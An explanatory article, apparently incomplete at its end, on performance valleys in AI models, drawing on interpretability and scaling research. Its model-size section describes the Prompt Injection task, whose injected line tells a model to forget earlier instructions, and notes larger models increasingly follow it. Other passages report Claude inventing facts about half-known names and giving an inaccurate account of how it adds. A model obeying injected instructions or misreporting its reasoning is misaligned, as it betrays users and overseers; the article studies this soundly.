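# Performance valleys: when AI models fail between two ways of solving a task, and why sparse test grids miss it

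## What a performance valley is and how a change of method produces one

A performance valley is a middle range of inputs, many of which an AI model fails on, even though it does clearly better on both easier and harder ones. Few would think to look for one, since people expect anyone who can multiply ten-digit numbers to be able to multiply six-digit ones.

Multiplication still illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, is connected to a calculator. It correctly answers 144 for 12 × 12 from memory, and it uses the calculator to get the right answer for two ten-digit numbers. Two six-digit numbers look almost small enough to multiply without the calculator, so much of the time the model guesses and gives a number of about the right size with wrong digits in it.

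The direct answer comes from a *heuristic*, a shortcut that gives right answers on some inputs without carrying out the full procedure. The calculator is a *general method*, a procedure inside the model or through a tool that stays reliable over a wide range of inputs. The *handoff* is the change from one method to another as some variable grows, here the number of digits. A *regime* is a range of that variable in which the model mainly uses one method. In this picture the valley lies around the handoff, between the shortcut regime and the calculator regime. The variable can also be the size of the model instead of a property of the input. An *evaluation grid* is the set of values at which somebody tests the model. A tester who tries two digits and ten digits has a grid of two points, both outside the valley.

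In 2024, Anthropic's language model Claude had a similar rule for when to use its tool for running JavaScript code. According to the tool's instructions, which simonw (2024) posted online in *The Analysis Tool Documentation*, Claude could do four-digit multiplication itself, five-digit multiplication was "borderline", and six-digit multiplication needed the tool. If this rule produced a valley, five-digit multiplication would be the place to look for it. A November 2025 update to Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* announced the tool's replacement by broader code execution.

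### How models do sums without a tool

The shortcuts researchers find inside language models are messier than a memorised table of products, which would be right on every entry and useless for any other product.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly used activation patching, which means running a model on one problem, overwriting a single component's output with its output on a different problem, and measuring how much the answer changes. In Meta's Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer (roughly 1.5% of the neurons there) were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons follow crude rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number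 is even. No single neuron computes 158, but each adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

The team sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of this kind and called the whole set a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applies to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The loss was large but far from total, as one would expect of a mechanism with many overlapping parts.

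What they found about errors matters more for valleys. One possible reason for a wrong answer is that too few heuristics apply to the problem. In fact the failed problems had, on average, more applicable heuristics than the solved ones. What they had slightly less of was the total push towards the right answer. So the shortcut seems to have no sharp edge at which it stops. It weakens, the model still produces a number, and a wrong number looks like any other. (The experiment kept to numbers up to about 1,000, so it does not trace the weakening over longer ones.)

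Wording can weaken the shortcut too. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The smallest model solved 21% of the multiplications in symbols and 73% in code. Such a big change in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a change of method, because the models used largely the same neurons in every format. In the largest model, the researchers took problems it had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the success into the failure. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication.

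Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, splits addition in another way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it adds 36 + 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the total at about 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but learns to do them separately, without such hints. A model that describes its own shortcut so poorly may also have little information for deciding when to stop using it, though the researchers did not test this.

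These findings call for some caution. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently from the ones they studied. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares the work on heuristics with other work that finds orderly digit-by-digit mechanisms, and concludes that there is no unified account yet.

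The argument about valleys needs only a direct way of answering whose accuracy falls as the numbers grow, and there is plenty of evidence for that. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found that every frontier model they tested lost significant accuracy in addition as the number of digits rose. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% through eight-digit multiplication, smaller models collapsed at four digits, and all of them failed at fifteen. The number of digits at which accuracy drops is changing quickly. *LLM Mental Math* is an informal check of 67 models on seven multiplications, the largest of them nine digits by nine. In June 2026 it recorded that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every one right in five attempts each.

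### A formula for the handoff

Let x be the variable, here the number of digits. Let h(x) be the accuracy of the heuristic at x, g(x) the accuracy of the general method, and s(x) the probability that the model uses the general method. The model's overall accuracy is then

A(x) = (1 − s(x)) · h(x) + s(x) · g(x).

Suppose that the calculator route gives the right answer 97% of the time at every length (the model sometimes copies a digit wrongly), so g = 0.97. All the numbers in the table are invented. The last two columns show A when the same handoff happens two digits earlier or two digits later.

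| Digits | h | s | A | Perfect choice | A, earlier handoff | A, later handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

At six digits the model answers directly 60% of the time and is right in 30% of those cases, which contributes 0.18 to its accuracy. It uses the calculator the other 40% of the time, which contributes 0.39. The total is 0.57, about forty points below its accuracy at two digits (0.99) or ten digits (0.97). A test at only those two lengths would miss the drop. Adding a test at eight digits barely helps, because the 0.92 there could easily be mistaken for noise.

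A little rearranging shows where the loss comes from:

g − A = (1 − s) · (g − h).

The model's shortfall against the calculator is the share of problems on which it still uses the heuristic, multiplied by how much worse the heuristic is than the calculator. With short numbers, the heuristic is as good as the calculator, so the second factor is about zero. With very long numbers, the model has stopped using the heuristic, so the first factor is zero. Both factors are large only for numbers of intermediate length.

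With perfect choice, the model always uses the better method at each x, so its accuracy is max(h, g). In the example, that is 0.99 at two digits and 0.97 beyond that, with no valley. Since the methods and problems are unchanged, the entire forty-point valley comes from how the model chooses between methods.

That conclusion depends on g being flat. Suppose instead that x is model size and that the general method only develops as models grow, so that g rises from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.9 while h falls from 0.9 through 0.5 to 0.1. Perfect choice then gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.9. Choosing better between the methods can't remove this dip, because the old method gets worse before the new one works well.

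### Late handoffs, wrong methods and interference

In the worked example, the heuristic has failed on most problems before the model stops relying on it. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the switch to the calculator comes earlier or later. Accuracy never falls below 0.90 if the switch comes two digits earlier, but is at or below 0.40 at both six and eight digits if it comes two digits later. A valley can also form when the model switches all at once. If it used the calculator only from eight digits up, accuracy at six digits would be 0.30, which is lower than when it mixes the two methods. Switching all at once at four digits instead would leave no valley.

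A valley can also arise because the model starts using a wrong method before the right one takes over. Anthropic describes an example outside arithmetic. When someone asks Claude about a person, it declines by default for lack of information. A signal for familiar names switches this default off, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to answer about an invented "Michael Batkin". If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the signal can still switch the default off, and Claude makes something up. Let x be how familiar the name is, and count declining as correct when Claude has nothing to recall. Claude then does well at both ends of the scale and badly somewhere in the middle, where the name is familiar enough to trigger an answer but Claude doesn't know the facts. Anthropic explained the mechanism but did not measure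 accuracy along such a scale, so the valley's depth and width are unknown.

The remaining cause is interference, in which the model combines parts of both methods in one answer. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59 by taking the number ending in 5 that is nearest to its rough estimate. An estimate of 92 would lead to the correct answer, 95. An estimate of 89, only six off, would lead to the wrong answer, 85, even though the last digit is right.

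Real errors can look like this. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. This doesn't prove that two methods collided, one giving roughly the right size and the other the right parity. A single imprecise method could produce the same errors, and models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such parity pattern.

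*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) gives more direct evidence of mixing. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, adds numbers with one to eight digits, and treated each of the 64 combinations of lengths as a separate task. For each task, they used activation patching to find the important attention heads, which are the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Sums of two equally long numbers depended on one group of heads, and sums in which one number had a single digit depended on a different group. For the other combinations, such as six digits plus three, the important heads included many from both groups, and the researchers suggest that the model uses parts of both circuits together.

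Yet they found no valley. Gemma-2-2b's accuracy only fell as the numbers got longer. The formula suggests that a change of method produces a valley only if a general method still works at the far end, and that otherwise accuracy falls without recovering. Gemma-2-2b seems to have had no such method for long numbers.

### How low a choice between methods can go

However badly a model chooses between two methods, the choice alone cannot take it below the worse of them. The weights 1 − s and s are never negative and add up to one, so A is an average of h and g. Write m for the smaller of h and g. Replacing both by m can only lower the result, so

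A ≥ (1 − s) · m + s · m = m.

At six digits in the example m is 0.30, and no value of s gets below that.

Interference has no such floor. Let b be the share of attempts in which the methods mix and c the accuracy of those attempts. Then

A = (1 − s − b) · h + s · g + b · c,

and nothing stops c from being lower than both h and g. Suppose that at six digits half of the attempts are mixtures that always fail, 40% are direct answers and 10% go to the calculator. Accuracy is 0.12 + 0.097, or about 0.22. The model would do better by guessing every time.

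A wrong method also enters the formula as an extra term with its own accuracy, and it too can take A below both h and g. A score under the floor therefore rules out a simple late handoff but does not distinguish between the other two causes. The errors might distinguish them, because a model that follows a wrong method should give answers that are right for some other question, while a mixture should give answers that neither method would produce alone. A score above the floor is less informative, because the average can stay above the floor despite a little interference.

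The proof of the floor holds for any single input, but the floor applies to the average over all six-digit problems only if the model's choice of method is unrelated to which problems suit each method. Suppose one method solves half of the problems and the other method solves the other half. Both score 0.50, but a model that always picked the wrong method would score zero without mixing the two on any problem. The safe floor is therefore the average of the lower of the two methods' scores on each problem.

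## Model size: tasks on which mid-sized models do worst

The best-documented valleys lie along model size, and many of the wrong answers in them would be correct for a different question. Most of these valleys come from tasks entered in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest that invited the public to submit tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organisers received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that the entrants could not use. Eleven tasks won a third prize. None won a higher one, largely because no submission included a strong case that failing the task would matter in practice.

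People find the tasks easy, and paid annotators agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every task. One task, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted. A typical question is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models picked more or less at random, while larger ones tended to pick "dog", as if the "not" weren't there.

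In another task, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. The final question is about David, who took a bet with a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and won. He was wrong to take it, since such a bet loses about 47 dollars on average. Small models guess here too, while many larger ones go by the outcome and answer that David was right.

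### What happened with a larger model

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training the largest took about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks accuracy fell with size and then rose again, which is known as U-shaped scaling. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on one, Repetitive Algebra, accuracy rose at every step. These are the six U-shaped tasks, with accuracy in per cent:

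| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| NeQA | Answer a question with a "not" in it | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
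| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise that "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" is valid | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |

The largest model scored higher than the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. On the other four tasks it still scored lower, and on NeQA it scored below chance. The swings on Modus Tollens probably have little to do with logic. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, the right answer to every question is "Yes", so a model can score 100% or zero depending on whether it tends to say "Yes" or "No" to this kind of prompt.

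Four sizes are also very few, and the bottom of a valley could be anywhere in the nearly ninefold step from 62 to 540 billion parameters. The left side of each U depends heavily on the 1B model, which differs from the others in more than size because it was trained on 40 billion tokens of text and they were trained on 780 billion. Without it, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens simply rises from 8B to 540B. For Hindsight Neglect, other model families support the initial decline, since their small models also scored near chance and their larger models scored well below it. An early version of the paper reported one U-shaped task too few because Wei had accidentally swapped the 62B scores of NeQA and Hindsight Neglect.

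The shape also depends on the prompt. Adding one solved example made three of the four inverse tasks U-shaped and the fourth flat. In Into the Unknown, the model has to pick the piece of information that would help answer a question. The example created a valley on this task, raising the 540B model's score from 36.7% to 47.9% but lowering the 62B model's from 36.0% to 24.3%.

Adding step-by-step reasoning to the example, so that the model would reason the same way before answering, removed several valleys. NeQA accuracy then rose from 53.7% at 1B to 89.0% at 540B, and Modus Tollens accuracy stayed above 99% at every size. On Sig Figs, the dip at 62B remained, and the largest model scored 32.5% with the reasoning, down from 72.8% with the same example without it.

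### Doing the wrong task well

Both teams explain the U with a *distractor task*, a task that a model could mistake for the real one and that leads to a wrong answer. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Mid-sized models can do the distractor but not the real task, so they reliably give the wrong answer. The largest models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. In NeQA, the distractor is answering the question as if the "not" weren't there. In Hindsight Neglect, it is checking who won. In one Sig Figs prompt, the real task is to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, which gives 94000. A model that rounds to two decimal places instead will choose the other option, 93786.33.

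A distractor is thus a wrong method that takes over before the right one, like the signal for familiar names that can lead Claude to make things up about a person. Unlike in the multiplication example, where the model does well on both short and long numbers, the small models on the left side of this valley are mostly guessing. They score higher than mid-sized models only because random guesses are right more often than a method that is consistently wrong.

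Wei and colleagues call their explanation "speculative" and did not test it. They also list a possible distractor for all eleven tasks, including Repetitive Algebra, where PaLM never got worse. So it seems easy to think of a distractor after the fact, and a task that has one won't necessarily show a valley. McKenzie and colleagues use the explanation for only four of the tasks, including NeQA and Sig Figs. They attribute other failures to memorised text that overrides the prompt, imitation of human mistakes, or examples that mislead the model, as in Hindsight Neglect. They expected larger models to recover where the cause was a distractor or misleading examples, and found the other cases harder to predict.

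The closest thing to a test comes from Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, a team that includes the creators of NeQA. They split the task into two skills, answering the original question and noticing the negation. A small formula shows how these combine. Let q be the model's accuracy on the original question and n the probability that it takes the "not" into account. There are two options, so ignoring the "not" turns every right answer into a wrong one and every wrong answer into a right one. If the two skills are independent, accuracy on the negated question is

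A = n · q + (1 − n) · (1 − q).

In an invented example with three models, the smallest has q = 0.5 and n = 0, the middle one q = 0.8 and n = 0.1, and the largest q = 0.9 and n = 0.95. Their accuracies on negated questions are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.86. The middle model does much worse than the smallest, even though it is better at both skills. When n is below one half, getting better at ordinary questions lowers accuracy on negated ones.

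In two families of GPT-3 models, Zhang and colleagues found that the first skill improved steadily with size, while the second stayed low and then jumped. If the jump came after the largest model, accuracy on NeQA fell as models grew (inverse scaling). If it came before the smallest, accuracy rose throughout, and if it came in between, the curve was U-shaped. More helpful prompts moved the jump towards smaller models, and GPT-3 produced all three curves with three different prompts. This is good evidence for the distractor account, but it covers only one task and 100 questions. The team drew those questions from a set where larger models were clearly better at the original versions, which makes the fall easier to see.

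### Prompt injection and the opposite shape

Mid-sized models did best on one of the eleven tasks, Prompt Injection. The prompt instructs the model to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. The last sentence is an instruction, for example to forget the earlier instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The correct response is to repeat or capitalise that sentence too.

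McKenzie and colleagues measured loss here, which is higher when a model gives the right continuation less probability. The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying. By about 10²¹ training FLOPs (the arithmetic operations that training takes), models had picked up the pattern and their loss was low. Beyond that point, loss rose in every family, apparently because the models had become good enough at following instructions to follow the injected one. When performance improves and then worsens with scale like this, it is called inverted-U scaling. Someone who had tested only models up to 10²¹ FLOPs would have expected models trained with more compute to resist the injected instruction even better.

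PaLM's performance fell from 1B to 62B parameters and partly recovered at 540B. Its loss was 0.3 at 1B, 1.8 at 8B, 2.2 at 62B and 1.7 at 540B, so the typical probability of the right continuation was about 74%, 17%, 11% and 18%. These numbers don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Loss can also rise because a model assigns more probability to a wrong continuation that it already rated as more likely than the right one.

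### Valleys that an average hides

On some benchmarks, accuracy barely changes over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, examined whether performance on easy and hard questions changes within the flat range. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, performance on the hardest group fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest group rose, fell and rose again. These changes roughly cancelled out up to about 3 × 10²² FLOPs, which kept the average flat. The average rose steeply once both groups were improving. Five other tasks showed the same pattern to different degrees.

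Their measure is a variant of the Brier score, a standard way of scoring probabilities. For each question they take the probability that the model gives to the correct option, divide it by the total for all the listed options, and call the result p. The score is

−(p − 1)²,

averaged over the questions. A perfect model scores 0 and the worst possible one −1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has p = 0.25 and scores −0.56.

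On the hard questions, the choice of score affects whether a valley appears. Suppose that p falls from 0.25 to 0.05 as models grow and then recovers to 0.20, while a wrong option stays at 0.40 or more after the fall. The score goes from −0.56 to −0.90 and back up to −0.64. Accuracy only records whether the right option comes first, so it is zero at both the second and the third size and shows no recovery. This fits what Wu and Lo found when they repeated the analysis with plain accuracy, where the hardest groups dropped to nearly zero and stayed there while the easiest kept their inverted U. Someone who only reads the model's answers would therefore see a fall on the hard questions but no valley.

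Some of the hard questions look like distractor cases. One asks where heat *doesn't* flow from. On average, the smaller models gave a 29% probability to an answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct answer.

But the sorting may have produced part of the pattern. A question counted as hard if the models below the threshold, the size at which accuracy starts to rise sharply, did badly on it. Suppose some of these models have strong but arbitrary biases toward certain options. Questions where those biases happen to favor a wrong answer would tend to count as hard, and questions where they happen to favor the right one would tend to count as easy. The smallest models might have no strong biases, and the models above the threshold weren't used in the sorting, so both would score closer to average on both groups. That alone would produce a U-shaped curve for hard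 questions and an inverted U for easy ones.

Two of the sample questions fit this suspicion. When asked what people make from cacao seeds, a model with 160 million parameters gave chocolate a probability of 71%, while a model with a billion parameters from the same family gave it 32%. On a hard question about reflected light, the same two models gave the right answer 2% and 18%, respectively. The larger model was closer to an even spread on both questions, and its lower figure for chocolate is unlikely to reflect a lack of knowledge. However, Wu and Lo found no such pattern on three benchmarks where accuracy improves steadily with size, so the sorting doesn't produce it everywhere. Sorting the questions with one set of models and drawing the curves with another would remove the bias.

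### The same tasks on newer models, and new dips

PaLM and GPT-3 are now outdated, and larger models do well on most of these tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered every Hindsight Neglect question and nearly every Modus Tollens question correctly, but it scored below chance on Memo Trap, and worse than all the GPT-3 models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the eleven tasks. All three stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The team varied how long each model reasoned, not its size, so the results don't show whether a small model of the same generation would still do badly on these tasks.

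The broadest evidence on current models of different sizes concerns images. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 open models from four families on standard benchmarks. All the models take pictures as well as text. The researchers compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family, separately for each category of question. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. In Jigsaw, a visual puzzle category, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and the one with 32 billion scored 62%.

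Most of these reversals happen partway through a family's range of sizes. When the team compared only the smallest and largest models of each family, the smallest was ahead by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 cases. They also report that 87% of the affected curves go both up and down with size, but a curve through six or eight models will often do that by chance. Their example of repeated peaks and valleys is a category on the mechanics of materials, where the eight InternVL3.5 models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. These are all multiples of 1/29, so the category probably has 29 questions, and the drop from the third model to the fourth would be four questions.

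The Jigsaw gap is too big for that explanation. But size may not be the cause, because models in one family can also differ in their training data and in the component that processes images. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step, about a quarter of the 375 reversals remained. Part of this drop came from smaller models getting worse.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) finds that forecasts can get worse as models become more capable, with no recovery so far. Models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop growing, such as infections in an epidemic. In simulated game worlds, more capable models made better forecasts over the shortest period (a rank correlation of +0.67 between general capability and forecast quality) but worse ones over the longest (−0.42). The more capable models put more weight on the growth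 continuing, but they did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds. General capability depends on more than size, though in a separate comparison of two Llama models, the larger one made worse forecasts of simulated epidemics.

### Which model to test

A valley over model size appears only when you compare models of different sizes, whereas a valley over inputs affects everyone who uses the model, because users will eventually enter an input that falls in it, such as a six-digit number. A valley over model size matters to people who choose between models, and most of all to people who test small models to predict how a larger one will perform.

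Extrapolating from small models can be badly wrong. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM's accuracy fell from 46.7% at 1B parameters to 20.0% at 8B, and a straight line through those two points leads to nearly zero, but the 540B model scored 88.3%. With prompt injection, extrapolation would instead overestimate larger models, which is more dangerous because the small models' results suggest that the problem is going away.

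It is hard to predict which tasks will behave like this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the others showed inverse scaling, ups and downs, or sudden jumps. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still lists U-shaped scaling among the obstacles to such predictions, and adds that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

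Filling gaps in the grid is also much more expensive for model sizes than for inputs. A tester can write a few hundred five-digit problems in a minute to check for a dip at five digits, but checking for one between 62 and 540 billion parameters requires training another model.

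## Number of examples in the prompt: when a few examples hurt and many help

It is easy to vary the number of *in-context examples*, the worked examples in a prompt from which a model can infer the task without further training. A dip in accuracy along this variable appeared as early as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made such prompts popular. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compared prompts with no example, one example and several on a wide range of tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no example, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several.

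Most of the other tasks had no such dip. On TriviaQA, for instance, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% and then 71.2%. The drop on LAMBADA was only 3.7 points, but it is probably not noise, because one example was also worse than none for the smaller models.

However, the prompt's format changed along with the number of examples. With no examples, GPT-3 continued the passage, but with examples, it had to fill in a blank at the end and give the answer after an arrow. The GPT-3 team guessed that models need several examples to recognise this pattern.

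### Retrieving a known task, then learning a new one

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) proposes a different explanation. With a few examples, a model mostly picks out a task it already knows from training (task retrieval), while with many it learns the new task from the examples themselves (task learning). If the first few examples lead the model to pick the wrong known task, its error rate rises before it falls, a pattern called early ascent. The wrong task acts like the distractor tasks that mislead mid-sized models.

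They give an example in which the prompt to GPT-3.5 contained the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

To analyse this mathematically, Lin and Lee replace language with simple functions. A prompt consists of pairs of an input x and a label y. Each task has a centre μ, around which its inputs lie, and a slope w, and y is w times x plus noise. (If x has several components, w is a list of slopes, one for each.) The tasks in the training data form clusters. Cluster m has a typical centre μₘ, a typical slope wₘ and a share πₘ of the data. These clusters and their shares are the model's prior, the distribution of tasks it starts from before it processes any examples.

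Examples then have two effects. The first is re-weighting: a cluster gains weight if it fits the examples well, both in where the inputs lie and in what the labels are. The second is shifting, in which each cluster's slope moves from wₘ towards the slope that fits the examples. Shifting is slow if the clusters are tight, since the model has then learned that tasks rarely differ much from their cluster's typical slope. Writing π̃ₘ and w̃ₘ for the new weights and slopes, the model's answer for a new input x is a weighted mean:

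answer = x · (π̃₁w̃₁ + π̃₂w̃₂ + …).

Retrieval dominates while re-weighting has the larger effect, and learning dominates once shifting does.

The early-ascent theorem concerns the cluster that fits the examples best on average, counting inputs and labels together. If always using this cluster's slope would give a larger error than the model makes with no examples, and the clusters are tight enough, then the model's expected error is higher with some number of examples than with none. A separate result shows that the error eventually shrinks towards zero, at least as fast as one over the square of the number of examples.

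### A case with two clusters

Lin and Lee's simplest case has two clusters with equal shares. In the first, inputs lie around +1 and the slope is −1. In the second, inputs lie around −1 and the slope is +1. The prompt's inputs lie around +1, as in the first cluster, but its slope is +1, as in the second.

The inputs therefore point to the wrong cluster, while the labels point to the right one. The inputs outweigh the labels because labels were very noisy in training, so a mismatched label is only weak evidence. On a typical example, the input multiplies the odds of the wrong cluster by e² (about 7.4) and the label divides them by e (about 2.7). The new input, which has no label yet, multiplies the odds by another e². For small k, the odds after k examples are about e^(k+2) to 1 in favour of the wrong cluster.

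Meanwhile, the wrong cluster's slope shifts from −1 to about 1 − 2/(1 + 0.00125k). The table shows the results of using these averages on a new input, x = 1, whose correct answer is 1.

| Examples | Weight of wrong cluster | Its slope | Model's answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −1.00 | −0.76 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.98 | 3.94 |
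| 100 | 1.00 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 3.16 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

With no examples, the answer is 0.88 × (−1) + 0.12 × 1 = −0.76. Four examples put almost all the weight on the wrong cluster, and the error takes more than 100 examples to return to its starting level. The model recovers by slowly shifting the wrong cluster's slope from −1 to +1, rather than by switching to the right cluster. When Lin and Lee averaged over random examples instead of using typical ones, the wrong cluster gained weight up to about 32 examples, and the error fell after that.

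This model also has the lowest possible average error on its training data. It fails on this prompt because the prompt combines inputs and a slope that hardly ever occurred together in training. In the multiplication example, a better choice between memory and the calculator would have removed the valley, but here a model that did better on this prompt would do worse on more common ones.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found early ascent in a different setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can continue a new sequence by retrieving the training chains that resemble it, or by counting which symbols follow which in the sequence itself.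 A weighted mean of four such algorithms matched the networks' predictions almost exactly, and the weights changed with sequence length. In networks trained for long enough on 32 chains, the error on new chains first rose with sequence length and then fell.

In their explanation, retrieval can get worse with more data even without a particular misleading task. The network blends many known chains when it has little data, but with more data it relies on the closest one, which can be further from the truth than the blend was. For example, if tasks are points with 90 coordinates, each drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared distance from a new task to the average of all tasks is about 90, and to another random task about 180. Even the closest of 32 known tasks will usually be at a squared distance well over 100.

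### GPT-4 and a sum that is always one too high

Lin and Lee also tested GPT-4 on a task that is easy to mistake for addition. Each example had a pair of two-digit numbers with "(?)" between them, and the answer was their sum plus one, as in "73(?)80=154". They prompted GPT-4 to answer directly and scored its answers against both ordinary addition and the new rule. No answer can be right under both, so the share of answers that followed neither rule can be calculated from the two error rates.

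| Examples | Error against addition | Error against the new rule | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% | 1.9% |

Three of the four sample replies that the paper prints for the case with no examples are requests for the missing rule or examples, so the high error there doesn't mean that GPT-4 couldn't add. One or two examples were enough for it to retrieve addition, and by eight examples it had mostly learned the new rule.

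With four examples in the prompt, GPT-4 followed neither rule reliably. It added normally 50.7% of the time and applied the new rule 39.5% of the time. Fewer than 10% of its answers fit neither rule, so its behavior looks more like switching between two methods than mixing them in one answer.

Whether this counts as a valley depends on the score. Accuracy on the new rule only rises, while accuracy on addition rises and then falls. The share of answers that follow the more common of the two rules does have a valley, going from 64% to 66%, 51%, 76% and 83% as the number of examples increases from one to sixteen. Someone who needs GPT-4 to behave predictably, whichever rule it follows, should avoid the middle of that range.

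### Random labels beyond 32 examples

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that, in tests with up to 32 examples, models did almost as well when the examples' labels were random as when they were correct. Task retrieval could explain this, since the examples would only need to show which task is meant. But Lin and Lee's theory predicts that the benefit of randomly labeled examples can't last, because with enough of them a model should start to learn the random labels.

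Lin and Lee therefore extended the experiment to longer prompts, using five classification datasets and five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The error eventually rose with random labels, but with correct labels it started to rise only with many more examples, so prompt length can't be the main cause. The original grid missed the rise because it ended before the change of method, not because its points were too far apart.

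### How far the theory goes

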